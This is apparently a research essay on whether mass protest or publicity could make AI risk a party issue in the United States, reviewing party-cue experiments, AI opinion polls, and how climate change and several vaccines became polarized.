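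In the United States, trade policy was long a subject that few voters cared about, but it became more prominent and more partisan at the same time. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which a pro-trade message from John McCain, a former Republican presidential candidate, could move both supporters and opponents. Guisinger argues that more discussion of trade might have made politicians more accountable for it if party had continued to matter little on the subject. But Trump made trade a theme of his campaigns, which both raised its profile and supplied a party cue. The history of trade therefore cannot show what the publicity would have done without him.

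In more recent experiments on such cues, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied where the two parties stood on a hypothetical free trade agreement. People were significantly less supportive if their own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it. A proposal to pause AI development could lose Republicans both through Trump's opposition and through Democrats' support.

How much a cue matters depends heavily on the issue. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) reanalysed earlier data and ran an experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that differences between issues alone produced between a third and two thirds as much variation in cue effects as researchers had seen between whole studies. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) traced such differences on international issues to how opinion was distributed before the cue. When almost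 all of a leader's supporters already believe something, his endorsement cannot raise their support much, but his opposition could change many minds. Large majorities of Republicans put AI safety before innovation, so a cue against safety measures could move more of them than a cue in favour.

Given these findings, it would be unwise to apply a number from begging bans or trade agreements to AI. In the worked example, the gap grows unless cues lose three quarters of their effect on a prominent issue, and Ciuk and Yost's result falls well short of showing that they do. Nearly all cue experiments also measure opinion minutes after the cue, and researchers have rarely gone back to see whether the effect lasted.

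### Experiments on AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly attached a party's name, or Trump's, to an AI policy. This is surprising, since such an experiment would be cheap and would bear directly on the worry that AI risk will become a party issue. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) studied how leaders cue the public about AI, but its experiment tested the effect of media coverage. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial that was due to end on 1 November 2026, sounds relevant, but its participants are asked to reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 between four organisations that deal with the consequences of AI.

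The Demand Progress poll comes closest to showing the effect of naming the parties. When asked about a bill to stop states passing their own AI laws, with no party mentioned, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make them, a gap of 10 points. A later question explained that Republicans wanted to add the ban to the annual military funding bill and that Democrats objected, and it included an argument from each side. On that question, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans opposed adding the ban, a gap of 33 points.

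The extra 23 points may not all come from the party names, because the second question also brought in military spending, national security and innovation. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, and nobody saw the second one without the names. The wider gap is consistent with a strong party cue, but this poll cannot measure how strong the cue was.

The largest relevant experiment is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, in October and early November 2024. Most of them read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation by a fictitious politician without a party. A control group read nothing. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue, so nearly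 all of them took it in.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. In terms of the worked example, nearly everyone received the message, the sender had no party, and acceptance was about equal across ideologies.

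The statements also tended to weaken people's initial beliefs. The pessimistic one increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Participants could then sign a petition for the technology, a petition against it or a balanced one. People who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less likely to want to sign anything, and those who did leaned more towards the balanced petition. This is nearly the reverse of the result for nanotechnology, where balanced information made people's opinions more divided.

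The subject may explain the difference. Battiston and colleagues wrote about jobs, which people on the left and the right both want to keep, whereas the nanotechnology text invited people to judge an industry. The study may also have missed a real difference, because each of its four groups had only about 1,000 Americans, and fewer once they were divided by ideology. The researchers measured polarization by comparing support for the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, which is different from measuring a party gap. By their measure, the statements did increase polarization among people over 65 and people who disliked technology. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

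Other work suggests that party divisions over AI would be easy to provoke. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that beliefs about who would gain and lose from AI already split along party lines. Two experiments outside AI policy support this. In a 2026 experiment, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The conversation changed people's minds 28% less if a short message had told them the chatbot was biased against their party. Seulki Lee-Geiller at the University at Albany (2026) found that people's views of AI in election campaigns depended on which party they thought was using it.

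An experiment on immigration is a good model for the missing one on AI. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches by Barack Obama and Trump, or recordings of an actor reading the same words, to separate the effect of the leader from the effect of the argument. Hearing the leader sometimes influenced beliefs beyond the effect of the words themselves. Researchers could do the same with Trump's remarks about slowing AI down, and question the participants again a month later.

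### Whether prominence makes leaders take sides

The worked example took the leaders' positions as given. Premise 2 would be much stronger if prominence itself caused leaders to disagree. Zaller's model does not cover that possibility, because it begins with the messages leaders send.

Research on state legislatures gives the premise some support. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies from the early years of AI policy, and finds broad support in both parties, even for kinds of regulation that might have been controversial. It attributes this partly to the absence of party cues, settled coalitions and clear definitions of the problem. It also lists four things that might end this agreement: competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, who takes part, and which committees and agencies handle the issue. Protesters could affect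 how the problem is defined and who takes part, but so could a technology company's lobbyists, without anyone outside the legislature noticing.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that public agreement may also keep an issue's profile low. They argue that parties look for issues that divide voters in their favour, and have seen little to gain from AI because the public's views are moderate and nobody knows who will gain or lose from it. If so, AI had a low profile in party politics because people broadly agreed about it, and the low profile was not what preserved that agreement. A campaign that made AI prominent without changing those views would then give politicians little reason to take opposite sides.

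That explanation fitted 2024 better than it fits 2026, now that the president has taken a side. Cues against slowing AI down already exist, and by the arithmetic above, the gap will tend to widen as more Republicans hear them. A march covered on the evening news might spread those cues, but Trump can reach Republican voters whenever he chooses, so campaigners cannot keep his position obscure by not protesting.

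## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

The parties had mostly divided over climate change before the first mass climate march, so mass protest cannot have caused most of the division. People who expect protest to divide the parties over AI risk often point to climate change because the two issues are similar. Scientists raised the alarm about both, campaigners on both want a treaty, and large companies stand to lose money if governments act on either.

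### When the gap opened

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the summer of 1988, when a severe drought and congressional hearings put it in the news. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013), a study of Gallup polls, found that in 1990 Democrats, independents and Republicans still worried about it almost equally.

No single survey question covers the whole period, so the table combines several. Gallup has asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun and whether human activity or natural change is the main cause, with the latest results in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* (2026). *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) traces responses to Pew Research Center's question on the cause back to 2016. Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming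 or that they are not sure, so fewer people in either party pick human activity, and its figures are not comparable with Gallup's.

| Date | Event or poll answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Worry about global warming | Guber | | | almost none |
| December 1997 | *Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases* | | | | |
| 1998 | The effects have begun | Guber | 46% | 47% | Republicans 1 point higher |
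| 2001 | Human activity is the cause | Gallup | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| 2006 | *Al Gore's film "An Inconvenient Truth"* | | | | |
| 2008 | The effects have begun | Guber | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| June 2009 | *The House of Representatives passes a cap-and-trade bill* | | | | |
| September 2014 | *People's Climate March* | | | | |
| 2016 | Human activity is the cause | Kennedy and Pula | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
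| 2018 | Human activity is the cause | Kennedy and Pula | 69% | 21% | 48 points |
| September 2019 | *Global climate strikes* | | | | |
| 2022 | Human activity is the cause | Kennedy and Pula | 77% | 24% | 53 points |
| 2026 | Human activity is the cause | Kennedy and Pula | 75% | 21% | 54 points |
| 2026 | Human activity is the cause | Gallup | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| 2026 | The effects have begun | Gallup | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

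The partisan gap on whether the effects of climate change have begun was 35 points in 2008 and 54 in 2026. About two thirds of today's gap therefore existed six years before the People's Climate March drew hundreds of thousands of people in New York in 2014, and the share was probably higher by the eve of the march. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, concluded from Gallup's polls that polarization grew rapidly in the first eight years of the century and continued to grow after 2008. The best known of the smaller climate protests before the march, the White House sit-ins against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, also came after 2008, in 2011.

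The gap between the parties in worry about climate change grew later. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about it. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, so the gap has widened from 34 points to 58. Worry jumped between the two waves of mass protest. The share of all adults who worried a great deal was typically in the low to mid 30s before 2017 and reached 45% that year, when Trump took office. The climate strikes came two years later, so they may have helped keep Democrats worried but cannot have started the rise.

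Republicans also did not change their minds about the cause of warming when the strikes took place. In Pew's surveys, 21% of them blamed human activity in 2018, 23% in 2019 and 21% in 2026. Almost all of the growth in the gap between the parties since 2016 came from Democrats. Gallup's results on worry are more consistent with a reaction against the strikes, because the share of Republicans who worry has fallen to a record low of 6% in 2026. But Republicans have had many other reasons since 2017 to worry less about climate change, starting with a president from their own party who called it a hoax.

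The parties still disagree more about some climate questions than others. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. That is more than the roughly 4 in 10 who favoured coordinating with other countries on AI in the Fox News poll, though Fox News offered acting independently as the alternative, which probably lowered its figure. Still, the comparison complicates the view that the parties agree about AI and disagree about climate.

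### The parties were dividing over more than the climate

One explanation for the gap is that, over the same decades, conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party. As a result, supporters of the two parties came to disagree about more and more issues, not just climate change.

Guber tested this by comparing global warming with other problems. She scored each person from 0 to 18 by adding up how much they worried about six environmental problems, including toxic waste and the loss of rainforests. She then estimated how much the score differed by party and ideology among people of the same age, education, income, race and gender. Party had three steps (Republican, independent, Democrat), as did ideology (conservative, moderate, liberal), so a liberal Democrat was two steps from a conservative Republican on each scale. In 2010, for example, the predicted difference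 between them was 4.46 points (2 × 0.96 + 2 × 1.27).

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by one step in party | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Points added by one step in ideology | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Difference between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat | 1.03 | 2.13 | 4.46 |
| Share of the variation in worry that the model explains | 2% | 5% | 16% |

The difference doubled in each decade, and it covers problems that no famous film had addressed. Ideology mattered less than party at first, but more than party by 2010.

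General sorting cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't explain why climate change divided the parties more than other problems did. In 2010 Gallup also asked about nearly a dozen national problems, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration. The parties were further apart on the quality of the environment than on any of these, and further apart still on global warming.

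### Politicians divided before voters did

Both parties once supported environmental laws. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act unanimously, and only one member of the House opposed them (Guber, 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). In 1990 the House passed further amendments by 401 votes to 25. One of the sponsors was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who later, as a senator, threw a snowball in the chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

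The laws of 1970 followed the first Earth Day, held that April, which was one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Guber, drawing on political scientists of the period, writes that the surge of public concern held party differences in check because members of Congress did not want to be seen opposing something so popular, and that they went back to the preferences of their own party's factions when attention faded. This is the opposite of Premise 2, which is that prominence divides the parties and a low profile keeps them together. The example is more than 50 years old, and the parties of 1970 each contained liberals and conservatives, so protest today might not have the same effect. But it is the closest environmental example of mass protest before a party gap, and over the following decade environmental laws passed with large majorities from both parties.

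Studies of voting in Congress found that Democrats supported environmental protection more than Republicans did as early as the 1970s. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters remained much smaller for another two decades. By 2013 the parties in Congress were more than 70 points apart in the League of Conservation Voters' ratings, which score members from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes.

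This order of events suggests that voters followed politicians in splitting by party over climate change. It does not explain why Republican politicians turned against climate policy in particular.

### Industry and the conservative movement

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap have argued that organized opposition made climate change a party issue. The end of the Cold War left conservative foundations and think tanks without their main adversary. Then the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro raised the prospect of international environmental regulation, which these groups saw as a threat to individual freedom and free markets. Between 1990 and 1997 they and their allies fought what became the Kyoto Protocol, contesting both its cost and the science behind it. Republicans won control of the House in 1994, which gave the opponents powerful allies in Congress. By 2002 the political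 consultant Frank Luntz was coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose environmental measures without putting off voters.

The money later became more concentrated. Dunlap and colleagues, as reported in DeSmog's *Americans Now More Politically Polarized On Climate Change Than Ever Before*, argue that a network of donors led by the brothers Charles and David Koch, whose business included oil refining, weakened the Republican National Committee's hold on the party and made rejecting climate science the normal position among leading Republicans. When Mitt Romney, who became the party's presidential nominee in 2012, accepted the basic science at a public meeting, commentators warned him that this was political suicide.

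The timing supports this explanation for politicians, who hardened their position after the opposition organized, but less so for voters. In 1998, after opponents had campaigned against the treaty for seven years, Republican voters were still as likely as Democrats to say that the effects of global warming had begun. If the think tanks moved public opinion, they did so slowly and probably through Republican politicians and commentators.

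McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 to examine who accepted the science. Among liberals and Democrats, people with more education were more likely to accept it and to be concerned about climate change. Among conservatives and Republicans, this relationship was weaker or reversed. So Republican doubt was not mainly due to ignorance that a better information campaign would have corrected. Educated conservatives may have read more of the think tanks' work, but they had also heard more from Republican politicians, and the polls cannot separate the two influences.

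### What the Kyoto campaign did to opinion

The best early evidence on voters comes from the autumn of 1997. Bill Clinton's administration opened a campaign for the Kyoto treaty on 6 October with a televised conference at the White House. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) interviewed 688 adults in the weeks before the campaign and another 725 after the treaty conference in December.

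The campaign quickly made the issue prominent. The researchers counted 214 newspaper stories and 12 television stories about global warming between July and September, then 519 and 224 between October and December. The share of people who had thought about the subject at least a moderate amount rose from 54% to 65%.

Yet public opinion as a whole hardly moved. Before the campaign 77% thought the world had been warming, and afterwards 79% did. The share who called warming a very or extremely serious national problem was 33% before and 32% after. But strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position, and strong Republicans moved away from it.

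In this case, publicity about climate change divided people along party lines within a few months, without mass protest. But the president and vice president led the campaign, and well-known Republicans opposed it, so the publicity and the party cues came together. Only 15% of the newspaper stories and 8% of the television stories in those months included anyone who doubted that global warming existed. Strong Republicans moved away from Clinton's position while the news mostly supported it, which looks more like a reaction to Clinton than to sceptical arguments. However, the count left out talk radio and paid advertising, where business groups were active.

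*American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998), a shorter account, called the changes beneath the surface "dramatic". Gallup's 1998 figures suggest a smaller change. That year, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had begun, so any movement among the strongest partisans had not yet separated the parties as a whole, at least on that question.

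### How much party leaders explain

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, separated the influence of leaders from that of conservative values by comparing doubts about human-caused climate change with doubts about evolution. Scientists agree on both, but many American conservatives doubt them. Conservative politicians talk much more about climate change than about evolution. How much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no bearing on their doubts about evolution. If doubt came from values alone, following the news should have made no difference to either.

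Conservatives who followed the news closely were more likely to doubt global warming but not more likely to doubt evolution, which suggests that stronger conservatism alone doesn't explain the difference. Tesler also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and all three pointed to a strong effect of ideological cues on opinion about global warming. The experiment is the strongest evidence of causation, because countries and decades differ in many ways besides what their politicians say.

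Britain's three main parties broadly agreed on climate policy between 2006 and 2010, but that agreement weakened afterwards, as Guber describes. A 2015 Pew survey of 40 countries still found the left more worried about climate change than the right in Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and the United States. Party leaders therefore seem able to widen or narrow a gap between left and right that would exist to some degree without them.

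Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins (2012) tracked American concern about climate change each quarter from 2002 to 2010 and also found that leaders influenced opinion. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely reflected what leaders were doing. Carmichael and Brulle later extended the work to 2013. Both studies measured overall public concern, so they are better evidence that leaders can change opinion than that leaders created the gap between the parties.

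The 2008 presidential election is hard to explain by leaders' positions. Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, held nearly identical positions on climate change that year, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016). Under Zaller's model, this agreement should have kept their supporters' opinions close. Yet Democrats and Republicans were already 35 points apart on whether the effects of climate change had begun. Republican voters may have been listening to members of Congress and radio hosts who disagreed with McCain, or reacting to Democrats.

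### Backlash against Democratic leaders

The second possibility is out-party backlash. Most accounts assume that Republicans became sceptical about climate change because people they trusted told them to. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that they also became sceptical because Democratic politicians, whom they distrusted, told them to worry about it.

The researchers first measured how public scepticism changed over time. Pollsters had asked about climate change in many ways, so they combined nearly 200 polls into two series, one quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and one annual from 1986 to 2014. They then used a computer to classify news coverage from the same years, which gave them matching series for possible causes of scepticism, including cues from each party's leaders.

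Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, and this was also true among Republicans. Because such a pattern could have other causes, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The results further supported the idea that the cues themselves affect opinion.

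The experiment matters because the time series could mislead. Fourteen years of quarterly data give only 56 observations, and 29 years of annual data give only 29, which makes it hard to separate causes that moved together. Democrats talk most about the climate when they want to pass a law or a treaty, which is also when industry advertises against it and Republicans speak against it. A statistical model can allow for these other influences only as well as they are measured, and news coverage misses some of them, such as what congressmen told their constituents or heard from donors. Even if Democratic cues always came first, that would not show that they were the cause, because Republicans might have been preparing to oppose a bill as soon as they knew it was coming.

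An experiment avoids these problems but has others. People who do online jobs for small payments are not a representative sample of Republicans, and reading a cue once in a survey may not have the same effect as hearing Al Gore's name repeatedly for ten years.

Republican leaders also kept Gore in their voters' minds. When heavy snow fell on Washington in February 2010, Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo and named it "Al Gore's new home". Another Republican senator, Jim DeMint, wrote that it would keep snowing until Gore cried "uncle". The two explanations therefore overlap, because a voter who turned against climate science after hearing such jokes was both following Republicans and reacting against a Democrat.

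Backlash also explains only the Republican side of the gap. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of Democrats who said the effects of global warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the Republican share fell by 6, so the gap widened mostly because Democrats became convinced. The science grew firmer throughout the period, and backlash may have kept Republicans from being convinced too, but no poll can show what they would otherwise have thought. Republicans moved more than Democrats on the cause of warming. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell by 24 points between 2001 and 2026, while the Democratic share rose by 18.

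### Whether Gore's film did it

Guber comes closest to the worry that protest would make AI risk a party issue. She suggests that Gore and his allies won public attention for climate change but also emboldened their opponents and politicized the issue, because attempts to raise an issue's profile often invite opposition. In her 2010 data, Republicans who said they understood global warming well were less worried about it than Republicans who did not, while the reverse was true among Democrats. The parties moved apart as people learned about the subject and where their leaders stood.

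The timing does not clearly support her argument. Guber's data, from 1990, 2000 and 2010, show Republicans already falling behind Democrats in 2000, six years before the film. According to a Big Think blog post on Gallup's survey after the film, worry rose among Democrats but Republicans responded little. The larger fall in Republican belief seems to have come afterwards. Pew found that the share of all Americans who saw solid evidence of warming dropped from 77% around the time of the film to 59% in 2010, mostly because of a decline among Republicans. By then Obama was president, the country had been through a deep recession, and the House had passed the cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits.

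Gore's film is also weak evidence that publicity by itself makes an issue partisan, because he had been a Democratic vice president and had narrowly lost the presidency to a Republican. A film with the same charts, narrated by a retired Republican general, might have been just as famous and much less divisive.

### What the case implies for protest about AI

Prominence, cues from party leaders and mass protest could each have made climate change a party issue, but they came at different times. The issue first became prominent in 1988, and in 1990 there was still almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans. Cues from party leaders began with the fight over the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and grew stronger over the next decade, as did the gap. Mass protest came in 2014, when the gap was already wide. This is fairly strong evidence that an issue can divide the parties without protest, and weaker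 evidence that prominence does little harm without party cues.

There were no large climate marches while the parties still agreed on climate change, so nobody knows whether such marches would have divided them. The climate case is therefore not evidence that early protest is safe. AI campaigners are marching while Republicans and Democrats still hold similar views of the danger, and the environmental movement's only precedent for that is Earth Day.

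How worrying the climate analogy is depends on which cause mattered most. If think tanks and industry turned Republican politicians against climate policy, campaigners could not have prevented it by not protesting, because those groups began organizing in response to the prospect of regulation. The AI equivalent would be companies and donors who oppose a pause, and they will respond to a serious bill whether or not there are protests for it. If Republican voters mainly followed Republican leaders, the equivalent is Trump's opposition to slowing AI down.

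Campaigners should be most concerned about backlash against Democrats, because they have some influence over it. A march where a well-known Democratic senator speaks, or a bill with only Democratic sponsors, could supply the kind of cue that Merkley and Stecula studied. But their evidence is about politicians in the news, so applying it to marchers means also assuming that Republicans see protesters much as they see Democratic politicians such as Al Gore.

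## Why some vaccines and technologies divided the parties and others did not

People who fear that protest will turn AI risk into a party issue also point to vaccines. Vaccines are a better test than climate change because Americans divided over some and not others, even when the diseases and laws were similar.

### Hepatitis B and HPV

The closest comparison is between the vaccines against hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. During the 1990s, states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school, with no political controversy. When legislators tried to require the HPV vaccine in 2006 and 2007, a national argument broke out. Colgrove (2010), in *School Mandates for HPV Vaccination*, counted bills in 41 states. Only Virginia and the District of Columbia passed one, and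 according to *The feminization of HPV*, Virginia made it so easy for parents to opt out that nobody can enforce the law.

*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013) attributes the partisan divide over the HPV vaccine to how Americans first heard about it, not to the vaccine itself. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) gives a more detailed account.

1. **Approval.** The manufacturer, Merck, asked regulators for a fast-track review, which they reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval covered only girls and women. A normal review would have taken about three years longer and covered both sexes.
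2. **Lobbying.** Merck paid for a campaign to make state legislatures require the vaccine. States normally leave such decisions to public health boards, which attract little attention. But Merck had a commercial reason to hurry, because a rival company was about to bring out its own HPV vaccine.
3. **Allies.** Merck enlisted Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered the vaccination of schoolgirls. Reporters discovered the payments, and the Texas legislature overturned his order before anyone had received a shot under it.
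4. **News.** Many parents first heard of the vaccine from political news, with headlines about promiscuity, and not from their children's doctor.

Some evidence suggests that a quieter introduction of the HPV vaccine would have worked. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine if states did not require it. Rhode Island required it in 2015 through its health department. While legislators were arguing about HPV, over 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine, so most parents did not object to vaccinating a child against a sexually transmitted virus.

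In an experiment early in the HPV vaccine controversy, Kahan and colleagues also found that people who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while people with egalitarian values tended to think the opposite. Balanced information increased the disagreement, as it had with nanotechnology. The researchers then attributed arguments for and against the vaccine to fictional experts, and varied the values these experts seemed to hold. The disagreement grew when each argument came from an expert who seemed to share the values of the people already inclined to accept it, and disappeared when the experts swapped sides. This is the strongest evidence for Kahan's account because it isolates the effect of the speaker's apparent values.

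The comparison between the two vaccines is weaker evidence than the experiment. The government has recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns since 1991, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025). That was 15 years before the HPV vaccine was introduced, and the parties grew further apart on many subjects during those years. The hepatitis B vaccine was also for both boys and girls, and parents of a newborn have less reason to think about teenage sex. Any of these differences could partly explain why the hepatitis B vaccine caused less dispute.

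The dispute over the HPV vaccine did not follow party lines neatly either. People in Kahan's experiment divided by cultural values, and a Republican governor issued the best-known order to vaccinate.

For AI, the case gives premise 2 some support, since a low-profile route through health boards seems to have kept the hepatitis B vaccine out of politics. But a company's lobbying, not protest, took the HPV vaccine off that route. Many of the measures that AI campaigners want, such as a treaty with China, have no such route, although an agency might require companies to report on their safety tests without drawing much attention.

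### What news of a controversy does to support

In *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010) tested whether just hearing that people disagree about a policy changes opinion. In the summer of 2009, when the HPV vaccine was rarely in the news, they showed 598 adults one of two invented news reports about a law requiring it for schoolgirls. The reports differed only in their headlines and closing sentences. In one, politicians and medical experts supported the law. In the other, they disagreed about it, but the report didn't give the opponents' reasons.

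Among people who read about agreement, 37.3% supported the law, compared with 22.8% of those who read about disagreement, a difference of 14.5 points. The effect also appeared among people who thought well of vaccines in general, and reading about disagreement did not reduce support for other vaccines.

This result gives AI campaigners some reason to worry, because protests create conflict and reporters like to cover it. But support may have fallen by similar amounts among supporters of both parties, which would not create a gap between them. Gollust and colleagues compared parents with other people, and those who had heard of HPV with those who had not, but did not report results by party.

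They also combined opposition from doctors with opposition from politicians, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. A voter of either party might reasonably hesitate over a vaccine that doctors disagree about. The researchers measured opinion just after people read a single report, so the effect may have faded later or grown stronger with repetition.

### COVID-19 vaccines divided the parties before there were mandates

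The party gap over COVID-19 vaccines opened before any vaccine was available. In the summer of 2020, Gallup asked people whether they would take an approved vaccine if it were free, and 81% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes. By late September, only 53% of Democrats said yes, and the gap had almost closed. In between, leading Democrats, including Kamala Harris, said they would not trust Trump's word that a vaccine was safe. The timing suggests that Democrats were following their party's leaders, although news that month could also have made anybody worry about a rushed approval.

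The table adds polls by KFF, a health research organisation. The 2026 figures come from Erzen's article *29% of MAHA Parents Say MMR Vaccine Risks Outweigh Benefits*, in the newsletter of Children's Health Defense, which campaigns against vaccines. The questions differ, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Event or poll answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
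| July–August 2020 | Would take a vaccine | Gallup | 81% | 47% | 34 points |
| September 2020 | Would take a vaccine | Gallup | 53% | about half | small |
| December 2020 | *Regulators authorise the first vaccines* | | | | |
| September 2021 | *Joe Biden announces a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers* | | | | |
| September 2021 | Have had at least one dose | KFF | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| January 2022 | *Thousands march in Washington against mandates* | | | | |
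| October 2026 | Confident that the vaccines are safe for children | Erzen | 77% | 21% | 56 points |

Biden announced his rule only days before KFF's survey, so nearly all the people who had been vaccinated by then had decided to do so before the announcement. The march came four months later. Mandates and the protests against them therefore did not create the gap, though they may have widened it or made it last. Protest against lockdowns is harder to rule out as a cause. It began in April 2020, before Gallup's first poll, and Trump encouraged it from the start. Republicans who disliked the government's response to the virus may have carried that dislike over to the vaccine.

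Leaders' cues explain the swing among Democrats in 2020 better than they explain Republican doubts in 2021. A party's most popular leader may find it harder to end a division than to start one. Trump's administration had paid for much of the work on the vaccines, and he was proud of them, but when he told a rally in Alabama in August 2021 to get vaccinated, some of the crowd booed. By then, Republicans had heard doubts from other politicians and from broadcasters, and the president urging them to get the shot was a Democrat.

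The partisan gap still depends heavily on the vaccine. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump pollster quietly tells Republicans voters still trust childhood vaccines*, the polling firm Fabrizio Ward asked 1,000 voters about three vaccines. Only 22% of Trump voters considered the COVID-19 vaccine important, but 69% considered the hepatitis B vaccine important and 77% the measles vaccine. At least 90% of Harris voters considered each one important, so the gap was at least 68 points for COVID-19, 21 for hepatitis B and 13 for measles. A general distrust of science or medicine among Trump voters cannot explain differences this large.

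### The gap spread to childhood vaccines

Before the pandemic, both parties supported requiring the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for school. The Pew report *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025) gives the share of each party who thought healthy children should need the vaccine to attend public school.

| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
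|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 83% | 79% | 4 points |
| October 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| March 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| October 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 points |

The gap between the parties grew by 30 points, 27 of which came from changes among Republicans. Most of the change had happened by March 2023, almost two years before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines, became Trump's health secretary. His actions in office could have caused only the last part of it.

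Gallup's figures suggest that the partisan gap over childhood vaccination began to open before COVID-19. In 2001, 66% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. In 2019, the figures were 67% and 52%, though TechTarget dates them to 2022. In October 2026, they were about two-thirds and 27%, according to WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026). The gap therefore grew from 4 points to 15 and then to about 40, with nearly a third of the growth coming before the pandemic. Gallup measured how strongly people felt, and a gap can open sooner on that kind of question than on one about policy.

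Republicans and Democrats disagree less about the MMR vaccine itself than about requiring it. Yam and colleagues found that 92% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought its benefits outweighed its risks. That gap is 14 points, while the gap on requiring the vaccine for school is 34. A requirement raises the older question of whether parents or officials should decide. CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides* reports that 71% of Republicans but 46% of Democrats wanted parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy. Similarly, the parties are closer on the danger of AI than on regulating it.

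The wording of a question also changes the gap between the parties. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of February 2026, reported in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026), found that 92% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans thought vaccines such as MMR were safe for children. That same month, Cardinal & Pine's *Most Americans disapprove of RFK Jr.'s changes to vaccine policy* (2026) reported a poll in which 83% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans opposed the administration's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. The parties differed by 11 points on safety and 60 points on the schedule changes. When asked about a president's decision, many people answer partly based on their opinion of the president.

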